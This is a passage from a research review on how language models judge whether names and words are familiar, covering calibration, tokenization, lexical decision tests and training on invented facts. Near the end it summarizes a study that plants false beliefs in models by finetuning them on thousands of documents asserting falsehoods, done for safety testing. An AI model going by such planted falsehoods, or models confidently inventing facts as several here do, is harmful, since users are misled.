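The study's findings about confidence are more directly relevant to familiarity. Before each attempt, the models rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that they could pick the right word from four options. These ratings barely predicted whether they would then produce the word (AUROC 0.50–0.59). The probability a model gave to "Yes" when asked the same question predicted this somewhat better (0.52–0.70), as did a probe on its internal state (0.58–0.72).

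Even these signals may not be specific to the model. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted failure far better than they did, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. A probe may mostly detect that some words are difficult for every model, just as the models' answers in Li and Shi's study seemed to reflect a name's general fame instead of the models' own knowledge of it.

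### Authors that GPT-4o recognizes but cannot name

Zhong and colleagues found an even larger gap between recognition and recall. They showed GPT-4o each paper's title and year with four author lists of equal length and asked it to choose the right one. The scores below are corrected for guessing with the formula (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recall is 1 minus the error score.

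In the first version, the three wrong lists contained random authors from the same field. In the other two, each wrong list differed from the true one by a single name. The replacement was either a random author from the field or a real collaborator of the first author.

| Citations | Recall | Random authors | One random replacement | One collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
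| 9–16 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 129–256 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| More than 4,096 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For papers with two citations or fewer, GPT-4o could name almost no authors, but it chose the right author list 84% of the time before the correction for guessing. Zhong and colleagues conclude that its failures come mainly from problems with retrieval rather than gaps in knowledge.

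Some of this success could come from guessing which names are plausible. Given a title about rice farming in Vietnam, someone who has never heard of the paper could still easily pick a list of Vietnamese names. Authors drawn at random from a whole field also look less like a team than people who have worked together. Using real collaborators as the wrong answers removes much of that advantage, and it lowered the score for the least-cited papers from 0.79 to 0.53.

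The remaining 0.53 is well above chance, but the lists may contain another clue. If the true authors are A, B and C, the wrong lists might be A, B, X; A, Y, C; and A, Z, C. Each wrong list contains a name that appears nowhere else, and the true list does not. A test-taker could use this to find the right answer without knowing anything about the paper. The clue is absent for papers with a single author and for those where the replacement falls in the same position in all three lists. Comparing scores on papers with and without the clue would show how much it matters.

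GPT-4o may also never have learned who wrote the least-cited papers. Zhong and colleagues searched two open collections of training text for each title together with its first author, and found close to zero matches on average for papers with four citations or fewer. Their search missed some matches because of differences in formatting, and GPT-4o's own training text may have included more of these papers. But if the model never saw a paper's title with its authors, it can only have inferred the answer.

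Xia and colleagues measured the effect of plausibility by replacing the right word with a wrong one that suited the definition. Models consistently chose this substitute for 29–41% of the English definitions. When the right word was available, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the substitute. Plausibility therefore explains a substantial part of multiple-choice success with words, but not most of it. The same test with author lists would show how often GPT-4o chooses a plausible list when the real one is missing.

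Even if GPT-4o does recognize the authors, this would not be familiarity without knowledge, because linking a title to the people who wrote the paper requires a stored fact about the paper. The result casts doubt on how much the Bielik models' wrong answers reveal about their knowledge. Brzezinka asked them only to produce descriptions, so they might have recognized correct facts about Lewandowski that they failed to mention.

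### When a false claim is only a guess

A model that describes something nonexistent may be guessing, without having judged the name familiar. Zhong and colleagues' prompt required a list of authors and gave no option to decline, so a model that did not recognize a title had to make up names. For papers with one author, three models gave an average of 2.5 names, of which 2.3 were wrong. They gave 3.1 names for single-author papers in medicine, where large teams are common, and 2.1 for those in mathematics. The guesses matched each field's authorship habits, which makes them look informed, but they don't show that the model had heard of the paper.

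The Bielik models almost always guessed, making direct assertions in 99.88% of their answers about athletes. The request for a one-sentence answer probably discouraged them from declining, but a model could still decline. When Brzezinka gave Gemma 4 12B the same prompts, it declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. A smaller version of Gemma 4 did not decline consistently for any athlete. Whether a familiarity signal leads to a refusal therefore depends largely on the model.

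Models also differ greatly in how readily they report partial knowledge. Xia and colleagues let 14 models reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue. Gemma 3 27B gave this reply to 4 of 1,503 English definitions, and Mistral 7B gave it to 1,468. The number of words that each model could recognize but not produce varied much less, from 132 to 521.

A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, puts a number on the willingness to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

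wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The formula excludes correct answers. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and one answers 36 of the remaining 40 wrongly while the other answers only 4 wrongly, they have the same accuracy but hallucination rates of 90% and 10%.

Leading models from late 2026 also differ widely. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the benchmark, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% on the current one. A low rate does not require much knowledge, since the third-lowest, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. The willingness to guess can also change without a loss of knowledge. The rate fell from 92% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy.

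These questions ask for particular facts, often about things familiar to the model, so the rate does not measure false familiarity. But a model that guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer might also describe many invented drugs, even if none of their names seemed familiar. Comparing models by how often they accept invented names is therefore risky. Comparing two invented names within one model, as Mo and colleagues did with dimicillin and dimiglimto, avoids most of the problem because the model's tendency to guess affects both names. However, a real ending also gives the model more to base a guess on.

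## How models read spelling through tokens

The form view assumes that language models respond to wordlikeness much as people do. But a language model receives tokens rather than letters, so two names that look nearly identical to a person can be quite different inputs to the model. A measure of wordlikeness that predicts people's mistakes may therefore not predict a model's.

### How a tokenizer cuts up a name

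Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the pair of adjacent units that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new unit. It repeats this until it has the planned number of tokens. If *t* and *h* are the most frequent pair, they become *th*, and a later merge may join *th* and *e* into *the*. Frequent words become single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits *obfuscate* into [ob, fusc, ate], as de Varda, Gatti and colleagues note in *Meaning Beyond Lexicality* (2024).

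Because the merges depend only on frequency, the tokenizer often splits words at points that mean nothing to a reader. Several English words that begin with *gl*, such as *glow* and *gleam*, relate to shining. *Pseudowords as probes* notes that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits *glitter* into [gl, itter], which preserves this clue to meaning, but splits *glisten* into [g, listen], which destroys it and leaves a token that spells an unrelated word.

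A one-letter misspelling can change all of a word's tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *development*, which is a single token. The misspelling *develoment* becomes [de, vel, oment], and *develfopment* becomes [dev, elf, op, ment]. Capitalization can also change the tokens. According to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2's tokenizer splits *Hawaii* into two tokens and *hawaii* into four. Two strings that are neighbors by the letter-based measures used with human readers may therefore share no tokens.

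Tokens can also mislead models about how similar two words are. *Pseudowords as probes* summarizes work by Haslett in which models overrated the similarity of the Chinese characters for "camel" and "tailbone", which share a token but not a meaningful part. The models also judged the French verb form *entrons* to be unlike *portons* and *sortons*, because the tokenizer had included the shared ending *-ons* in a longer token, *rons*.

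One anecdote suggests that tokens may even shape the meanings that models invent. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) describes how ChatGPT explained *besperple*, an archaic word for "bespatter", by splitting it into a prefix *bes* and a root *perple*. The tokenizer apparently cuts the word in the same place, although the English prefix is *be-*.

### Guessing what Italian pseudowords mean

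The October 2026 study *Pseudowords as probes* tested whether models pick up the hints of meaning that people find in pseudowords. It reused two Italian experiments, each with 50 questions and 60 native speakers. In the first, people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two pseudowords, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In the second, they saw a pseudoword, such as *troganerio*, and chose between two real words, such as *plotone* (platoon) and *assessore* (councillor).

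Five models answered the same questions three times under each of two prompts, one of which told them to answer as a young native speaker. The researchers took each model's majority answer and calculated how often it matched an individual person's choice. Guessing would match 50% of the time. They compared the models with fastText, which works from letter fragments instead of tokens. The ranges in the table cover the two prompts.

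| Model | Agreement with people, pseudoword options | Agreement with people, real-word options |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva 7B | 54.8–58.8% | 44.3–50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 50.2–53.8% | 56.4–59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2–54.3% | 55.5–58.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5–52.8% | 55.5–58.3% |
| o4-mini | 54.2–56.1% | 57.8–58.5% |
| fastText | 66.3% | 58.1% |

Only Minerva reliably beat chance when both options were pseudowords, and it did so under only one of the prompts. The other four models did about as well as fastText when the options were real words.

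The researchers also used fastText to measure how much closer one option was to the target than the other. A larger difference made people more likely to agree with fastText, but not reliably more likely to agree with the language models, except for DeepSeek-R1 in the second experiment.

The gap in the first experiment is larger than it looks. People disagreed so often that always giving the majority's answer would have matched individuals at most about 71% of the time. fastText came close to that limit, but it had an advantage because the experimenters had used it to choose the options. Every question offered one option that fastText scored as related and one that it did not. Some of the language models' answers were also close to random. o4-mini gave the same answer in all three runs for between 16% and 32% of the questions, depending on the task and prompt, compared with the 25% expected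 from coin tosses.

*Pseudowords as probes* offers two possible explanations. One is tokenization. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the pseudoword *mesetta* into [mes, etta], which isolates a real Italian ending for small things, but it splits *silargloipe* into [sil, arg, lo, ipe], which isolates nothing useful. If this is the reason, models should agree with people more on strings like *mesetta*, but the study does not report that comparison. The other explanation is that most of the models had seen relatively little Italian. This fits the finding that Minerva, the only model trained with Italian as a primary language, did best with the pseudoword options.

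Neither experiment measured familiarity. Someone can guess what *silargloipe* would mean without claiming that it is a word, and a model that guesses badly might still rate *mesetta* as more familiar. The models are also old, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and the newest of the five, o4-mini, from April 2025.

The result also doesn't apply to every kind of clue. Mo and colleagues found that models responded strongly to the endings of drug names, and that how the tokenizer split the names did not explain the strength of the response. Even much older models captured some of the meaning that people see in English pseudowords. De Varda and colleagues compared people's written definitions of pseudowords with the internal representations of 18 models, none larger than 2.8 billion parameters. A pseudoword's representation was closer to the definitions people had given for it than to those for other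 items. They had removed definitions that shared a token with the pseudoword, so shared tokens cannot explain this.

### How much of the spelling gets through

Models can keep most of their performance when text is split into tokens in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) split the text of standard benchmarks into tokens at random instead of in the usual way. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. When every character was a separate token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

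Models handle words split into unusual pieces partly by rebuilding the original words internally. Kaplan and colleagues artificially split words that are normally a single token, such as *cats* into [ca, ts]. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the state at the last piece was closest to the representation of the intact word in more than 80% of cases. For typing errors like *develoment*, this happened in about 40% of cases. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found similar recovery from single characters and from random splits, though longer tokens were harder to rebuild.

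Models can also learn something about the letters inside their tokens. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) explains that English spelling limits which letters can follow which, so a token's neighbors within a word give clues to its spelling. Giving a model smaller units does not always help. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), a model that reads single bytes did best on some spelling tasks but did not outperform the others overall.

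The same tolerance appears with the names of real people and things. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* tested 13 models on the same factual questions, using different names for the same subject. Switching to a spelling variant, such as "J M Coetzee" without the periods, affected whether the answer was correct less often than switching to an alias or abbreviation. Common errors in the name generally fell in between. But even a one-letter change can make the answer wrong. Pythia 12B correctly gave Stan Coveleski's occupation as baseball player but called "Stan Covaleski" an actor.

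A model can therefore connect similarly spelled strings even when they share no tokens. But most of the examples above involve strings close to something the model already knows, and the model treats them as that known thing. This would make an invented name more likely to pass as familiar when it looks like a misspelling of a real one. The examples are weaker evidence about names like Clutterine, which resemble many drug names without being close to any one of them.

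A name's overall look can still sway newer models. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to classify a person's name as a place or an organization if it looked like the name of one. This finding is about what kind of thing a name refers to, however, not whether the name is familiar.

### Words and nonwords inside the model

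If models responded only to wordlikeness, they should confuse real words with nonwords that look like them. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens. To make nonwords, they shuffled the tokens among the words but kept each in a natural position, so that *ing* from "directing" still came at the end. They then took the model's internal state at each string's last token and classified the string as a word or nonword based on its four nearest neighbors.

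In the first layers of Llama 2 7B, accuracy was little better than chance, but it reached 89% by layer 13. At the second-to-last token, before the model had received the whole string, accuracy was only 61%. The model must therefore be reacting to the completed word, and not just to tokens that often occur together.

The model took nonwords such as *nonwith* and *quadruropic* for real words, apparently because they closely resemble English words. The real words it took for nonwords tended to be rare or complex, such as *Unitarianism*. Limited exposure may explain those errors, but the experiment cannot separate exposure from knowledge because the model had neither seen the nonwords nor learned anything about them.

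Kaplan and colleagues also tested pseudowords from a standard psychological database. These look much more natural to people than shuffled tokens do, but the classifier distinguished them from real words more easily. Perhaps familiar tokens in familiar positions mislead a model more than a pronounceable spelling does. However, the database contains only single-syllable strings, so the classifier might have relied on their length.

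Feucht and colleagues found another sign that models treat known words and names as units. They trained probes to read nearby tokens from the internal states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a phrase like "Star Wars", information about the phrase's tokens faded quickly in the early layers, as if the model had replaced the pieces with a representation of the whole. Other tokens did not show this pattern.

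In principle, this erasure could measure how familiar a name is. Feucht and colleagues suggest trying it on plausible fictional towns and people who are not famous, but they tested only known names. The method is also still crude. When they used it to search Wikipedia articles for the units that Llama 2 treats as wholes, 45% of the results were multi-token words or names, and the search missed nearly all the multi-token words and names in the articles. With Llama 3, only 5% of the results were multi-token words or names.

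*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a model assembles a word. Busigin and Pinter split 8,933 single-token words in two and measured how closely Llama 2 7B's late internal state for each split word matched its state for the intact word, with 1 being a perfect match. The split [po, or] scored 0.91 against "poor", while [err, or] scored only 0.48 against "error".

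Both splits end in the same token, so the difference must come from what attention carries over from the first token. In the model's second layer, Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the last token from the run on "poor" into the run on "error". This moved the final state 53% of the way towards "poor". They then compared words with the same first token, such as [fo, lder] and [fo, od]. For these words, copying the attention output did almost nothing, but copying the output of the MLP block in the same layer closed 53% of the gap between the final states. Attention evidently passes on a signal about the earlier token, and the MLP combines that signal with the current token.

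The same division of labor appeared in all twelve models they tested, although in some it took up to ten layers. A simple probe on Llama 2's early layers predicted whether the assembly would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences.

Whether a model recognizes a word split into tokens can depend on where it is split, even when the letters are the same. Llama 2 treated [ad, vanced] much like the intact word "advanced". After [advance, d], it predicted continuations such as *raft* and *iet*, as though the *d* were the start of "draft" or "diet". A measure based only on letters could not capture that difference. Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have a single-token form for comparison, so their results may not apply to names that the tokenizer always splits.

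*Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared a model's internal states for matched real and fictional people. The states for Tesla and Curie pointed to "alternating current" and "radioactivity", while those for the fictional names pointed only to fragments of the names themselves. This is a small piece of evidence that a model may fail to combine the fragments of an invented name into anything it has information about. A model could still build an answer from the fragments, so the result is compatible with the borrowed drug facts that Mo and colleagues found in finished answers.

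### Lexical decisions without a yes or no

Researchers can also give a language model a version of the lexical decision task without asking it anything. They compare the probabilities it assigns to a real word and a matched nonword, and count the more probable one as its choice. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* did this with 1,000 frequent and 1,000 rare English words, for example pairing *sending* with *monding*. It compared ordinary models, which read subword tokens, with ones that read single characters. The table gives some results for the frequent words, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

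| Model | Parameters | Word alone | In a fitting sentence | In an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, subword | 14 million | 66.6% | 90.5% | 71.4% |
| Pythia, subword | 1 billion | 87.5% | 97.7% | 76.6% |
| Llama, subword | 30 million | 83.6% | 92.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama, character | 22 million | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.0% |

The two Llama models were trained on the same 10 million words, so the character model's advantage does not come from more training text. Subword models nearly caught up when the word appeared in a sentence that fitted it, but an unrelated sentence helped much less. A fitting sentence favors the real word through meaning and grammar, so it is a poor test of whether a model recognizes the word itself. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and accuracy rose steadily with size among the Pythia models.

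Part of the subword models' trouble may come from the study's scoring, which averaged surprisal over a string's tokens. Averaging can favor nonwords. Suppose a real word is a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so its surprisal is 9.2. A nonword is two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a surprisal of 6.9. The nonword has the lower average, so it counts as the model's choice, even though its total probability is 100 times lower than the real word's. This might explain why a subword version of GPT-2 chose the real word only 35.6% of the time for frequent words, which are usually single tokens, but 79.1% of the time for rare ones.

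A more basic problem is that a real word may be more probable simply because it is more wordlike. In *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, Ku and Pierrehumbert (2026) found that the real word had the more typical sequence of sounds in 70.3% of an older set of test pairs. Always choosing the more wordlike string would therefore score about 70% without any knowledge of words.

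They therefore built a set of 4,129 pairs. In about half, the real word and the pseudoword had about equally typical sounds. In the other 2,000, the pseudoword sounded more typical. On these reversed pairs, all eight of their models scored near or below chance. The models' probabilities evidently followed wordlikeness even when it led to the wrong answer.

These models were also very small, with at most 92 million parameters and 100 million words of training text, and most took sounds as input instead of spelling. A large model that has seen a real word thousands of times might well choose it in a reversed pair. Wordlikeness could explain all of the character models' success in the earlier study only if the real words in that study were almost always the more typical strings. But the reversed pairs show that a high probability alone is not evidence that a model knows a word.

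### Asking chat models whether a word exists

Vocabulary tests for people often include pseudowords to catch test-takers who claim to know every word. In *Establishing vocabulary tests as a benchmark for evaluating large language models*, Martínez, Conde and colleagues gave two such tests to seven chat models in October 2023. They asked whether each item was an existing word in English or Spanish. The models accepted at least 87.5% of the real words in both languages, but varied widely in how well they rejected pseudowords.

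| Model | English pseudowords rejected (of 20) | Spanish pseudowords rejected (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 | 19 |
| PaLM 2 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19 | 17 |
| Llama 2 70B | 17 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 19 | 0 |

In English, even these old models rejected most strings like *mensible*, so a plausible spelling alone was not enough to make them answer yes. In Spanish, Mistral answered yes to every item, and the models gave meanings for the pseudowords when asked. Spanish made up only 0.13% of Llama 2's training text. A model that has seen so few Spanish words may judge a string by whether it looks Spanish, or it may answer yes regardless of the string. The test cannot distinguish these two explanations because it had no implausible strings. The Spanish test was also designed to be harder, and some of its pseudowords are real words in other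 languages, such as *terzo*, which is Italian for "third".

### Which measure of form to use

Testing the form view requires a measure of how wordlike each name is, and the choice of measure can decide the result. If researchers measure a kind of wordlikeness that models do not respond to, they will wrongly conclude that form has no effect. They will overestimate the effect of form if their measure also reflects exposure or knowledge.

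Counts of letter neighbors let researchers compare models with people, but they miss how the tokenizer splits a name and are nearly useless for long names. Token count is simple, but it mostly reflects frequency and seems to have little influence of its own. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' success on a task that constrained a word's letters fell as the number of letters rose (a partial correlation of −0.45) and much less as the number of tokens rose (−0.11). Researchers should match names on letter count and token count, but neither measures wordlikeness.

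Comparing names by their shared tokens comes closer to comparing what a model receives. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) built names for fictional places from the tokens of real place names, such as *Bergadena* from Bergamo and Pasadena, and compared them with random codes. When a model learned facts about new places, what it forgot depended on how much its internal states for the new names overlapped with its states for names it already knew. But shared tokens can carry knowledge, as the real drug name does in "levamisole dermatitis". Researchers also cannot count shared tokens when a company keeps its tokenizer private.

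The tested model's log-probability is the worst measure for separating the three views because it mixes form with exposure and knowledge, as it did in PhantomBench.

A log-probability from a separate, much simpler model avoids most of this. Ku and Pierrehumbert scored each string by how predictable each sound is from the two before it:

S(w) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₁)

They estimated the probabilities from a word list in which each word counts once, however common it is, so a string's own frequency does not raise its score. The same formula works with letters and a list of real drug names. The final *e* would raise Clutterine's score, because drug names often have *e* after *in*, and the opening *zx* would sharply lower Zxqvort's, because *x* almost never follows *z*. The list should exclude the names being tested, or the real ones would have an advantage.

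The score falls with length. A five-letter name in which every letter has a probability of 0.2 scores −8.0, and a ten-letter name with equally predictable letters scores −16.1. This is another reason to match names for length. The score is also based on only three letters at a time, so a name would score little higher for containing a long familiar part such as *levamisole*.

For a fair test, the best main measure of form is therefore this letter-sequence score, applied to single-word names matched on length and token count. Where the tokenizer is public, researchers should also record how many tokens each invented name shares with real names of its kind. If models more often accept names with many shared tokens, even when letter scores are equal, they respond to familiar tokens and not just to spelling that looks right to a person.

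## Experiments that change the knowledge or the name and hold the other fixed

Matching names on form does not separate how often a model has read a name from what it knows about the bearer. To separate them, researchers can train a model on made-up facts, so that they know how often it has read each name and what it has read about the bearer, or they can ask about the same person under a different name. A familiarity judgement that detects stored knowledge should change when the knowledge changes, even if the name stays the same, while one that depends on the string should change with the name, even if the person is the same.

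Most of the experiments so far give only indirect evidence about familiarity, because they measured other things, such as whether an answer was right or which of two people a model preferred. They also used models much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

### Strangers with ordinary names

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on invented biographies of about 64,000 people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city. The names combined 900 first and middle names with 1,000 surnames, so about 64 people shared each surname. They then tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data but whose names came from the same lists.

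A model that has no information about a person should give every possible answer the same probability. With 100 possible majors, each should get 0.01, and the surprisal of the right one is then 4.6. If the model instead gives one wrong major a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally, the surprisal of the right one rises to 6.9. An average surprisal above 4.6 is therefore a sign of unwarranted confidence.

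The model confidently predicted wrong attributes for the unseen people, though less confidently than it predicted attributes of people in its training data. This overconfidence appeared at about the same time as the model's first knowledge of individuals, after a long plateau in which it had learned how common each attribute was but not who had which.

The form of the names cannot explain why the model was more confident about the seen people, since both groups' names came from the same lists. The difference could come from exposure to the names or from knowledge of the people, because the model never read a name without also reading facts about the person. The plateau is weak evidence against exposure, because confidence in a person's major can hardly rise before the model has learned any majors. The names may already have become familiar while the model was reading them during the plateau,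 even though it was not yet confident about anyone.

The model's wrong predictions about strangers fit better with the view that it judges names by their form. An unseen name shares each of its parts with dozens of seen names, and the model's internal state for it may be close to its states for some of those people. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this would make strangers harder to distinguish from known people, but they did not test whose facts the model was using. The model also had no option to abstain, so its predictions do not show that it judged any name familiar.

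Another part of the study removed the model's knowledge of people without changing their names. When the researchers trained the model further on only new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps. Its attention to the original names barely changed, which suggests that the damage was in the facts stored in the MLP blocks. A familiarity signal that detects stored facts should have weakened along with them, while one based on past exposure might have survived. The researchers measured only how well the model predicted attributes, so whether the signal weakened is unknown.

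### New facts and old self-judgements

Fu and colleagues measured models' self-judgement before and after their knowledge changed. They trained seven models on the answers to factual questions, then tested the models' accuracy and their answers to "Can you answer this question correctly?" The AUROC in the table measures how well the self-judgement scores separate questions the model got right from those it got wrong. The last column shows the AUROC after further training on the self-judgement question.

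| Model | Accuracy before → after fact training | AUROC before → after fact training | AUROC after judgement training too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 → 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 → 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.84 |
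| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.74 |

Accuracy rose in all seven models and AUROC fell in six. But most of the falls were small, and the two smallest models were close to guessing from the start. Only Qwen2.5 3B lost nearly all of its ability to judge itself. The 7B model's AUROC fell much further in a separate experiment with trivia questions. Training raised its accuracy on the questions it was taught from 68% to 87%, but its AUROC on them fell from 0.70 to 0.46, which is slightly worse than guessing.

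An AUROC can fall even if the self-judgements do not change. Suppose a model gives scores of 0.8 and 0.7 to two questions it can answer, and 0.4 and 0.3 to two it cannot. The AUROC is 1. If training then teaches it the answer to the question scored 0.3 but the score stays the same, the questions it can answer have scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, the other has 0.4, and the AUROC drops to 0.67. In practice the scores did change. Some models more often judged that they could not answer questions they got right, while the larger Qwen models more often judged that they could answer questions they got wrong.

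Training on self-judgement alone had the opposite effect. AUROC rose in all seven models, while accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points in six of them and fell by 14 points in the smallest. Stored facts and self-judgement can therefore change separately. This supports the weaker form of the third view and counts against the idea that a model's stated judgement simply reflects what its weights contain.

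Factual recall and self-judgement also seem to depend on different layers. Fu and colleagues scrambled the subject of a question, then restored the model's original internal state one layer at a time to see which layer brought back its yes-or-no answer. The effect was strongest about two thirds of the way through the network. An earlier study that used the same method on other models placed factual recall about one third of the way through. Training on facts also changed the early and middle layers most, while training on self-judgement mainly changed the late ones. But a yes-or-no answer has to form near the output, so we would expect a late peak whatever the judgement is based on.

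The model is judging whether it knows a particular fact, so it could correctly answer no about somebody whose name it finds familiar. Training on short answers might also disrupt how a model handles yes-or-no prompts in general. The lower AUROC would then show little about how the model normally judges what it knows.

The judgement also shifts with what the model has just written. On math problems, Qwen2.5 7B's score moved towards 0 or 1 as Fu and colleagues gave the model more of its own attempted solution. This resembles Koriat's theory, in which the feeling of knowing grows with the amount of information that comes to mind. However, they checked whether the score predicted the model's final yes or no, not whether the solution was right.

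### Repeating one fact about a name

Training on a fact normally adds mentions of the name too. To keep the number of mentions fixed, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, gave each of 100 fictional people 40 training sentences. The number of sentences linking the person to a particular institution ranged from 2 to 28. Two more linked the person to a second institution, and the rest repeated a neutral fact.

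The people were paired so that if training linked one mostly to institution F and rarely to B, it linked the other mostly to B and rarely to F. In the test, the model read short biographies of both people and had to identify which one a question described. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so the institution did not help identify the answer. The researchers measured how much more the model favoured the wrong person when the shared institution was the one that training had mostly linked to that person. A score of 0 means the training made no difference.

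| Sentences linking person and institution (of 40) | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 28 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The scores are averages over three training runs, and the preference grew with the dose in all nine runs. Its size varied widely between models. The scores are differences in log-probability per token, so Ministral's 0.56 means that switching institutions multiplied the ratio of the wrong name's probability to the right one's by about 1.8 per token. For Llama, with a score of 0.06, the factor was only 1.07.

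The form of the names and their total exposure stayed the same while the preference changed, so neither can explain the change. A model evidently builds up each association with a name according to how often it reads that association, separately from how often it reads the name. This fits the weaker form of the knowledge view, in which a model detects associations. The misleading institution was a true part of both biographies, but it still shifted the model's preference towards the wrong person.

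Tong and colleagues measured a preference between two people whose biographies were both in the prompt. They did not test whether the model knew either person, so the experiment does not show that the people with more repetitions became more familiar. They also trained only the last four blocks of each model and froze everything before them. Ferrando and colleagues found their most general known-entity latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2. If the models Tong and colleagues trained have similar signals in similar places, the training could not have changed those signals.

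### False documents about other things

A side test in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) comes closest to testing a model's claim to know something. They wanted to give models false beliefs, which can be useful in safety tests. The usual method is to train a model on thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false statement as true. They collected false statements, including that light travels slower than sound in air, and trained 25 copies of Qwen3 8B this way, each on 10,000 documents about a single false statement.

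They then tested whether this had damaged the models' ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They gave each model text such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Orrenite is an invented mineral, which they paired with the real mineral olivine. There were 24 such pairs, including the invented Ondari River and the real Irrawaddy. Another 24 pairs matched famous fictional things, such as Hogwarts, with real ones, such as Eton College. "Separation" is the average probability of "real" for the real names minus the average for the invented or fictional names.

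| Names | Model | "Real", for real names | "Real", for invented or fictional names | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | Trained on one false statement | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Invented | Trained with statements in the prompt | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| Famous fiction | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fiction | Trained on one false statement | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
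| Famous fiction | Trained with statements in the prompt | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |

The original model's results are evidence against the form view. Orrenite has a standard mineral ending, and the other invented names are just as plausible, but the model gave "real" an average probability of less than 1%. However, the question offered "fictional" as an alternative, which may have made the invented names easier to reject.

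After the models were trained on a false statement, the average for invented names rose to 34%. None of the three views explains the rise. The names were the same as before and were not the subject of the training documents, so their form and the models' exposure to and knowledge of them had hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that the models had become more prone to call anything real, which in signal detection terms is a shift in the criterion.

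Separation can fall without a loss of sensitivity. If every invented name scored 0.34 and every real name scored 0.96, the model would still rank every real name above every invented one, so the AUROC would be 1. The averages alone can't show whether the model ranked the names this way.

The figures do allow a rough check on whether the shift was general. A probability *p* can be converted to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), a scale on which a constant push towards "real" moves every name by the same amount. The average for invented names rose from −4.8 to −0.6, and the average for famous fiction from −6.2 to −2.7. These increases, 4.2 and 3.5, are close enough to suggest one general push. Hogwarts may have stayed near zero only because it started lower, not because the model knew the Harry Potter books. The real names already had probabilities close to 1, so they had little room to rise.

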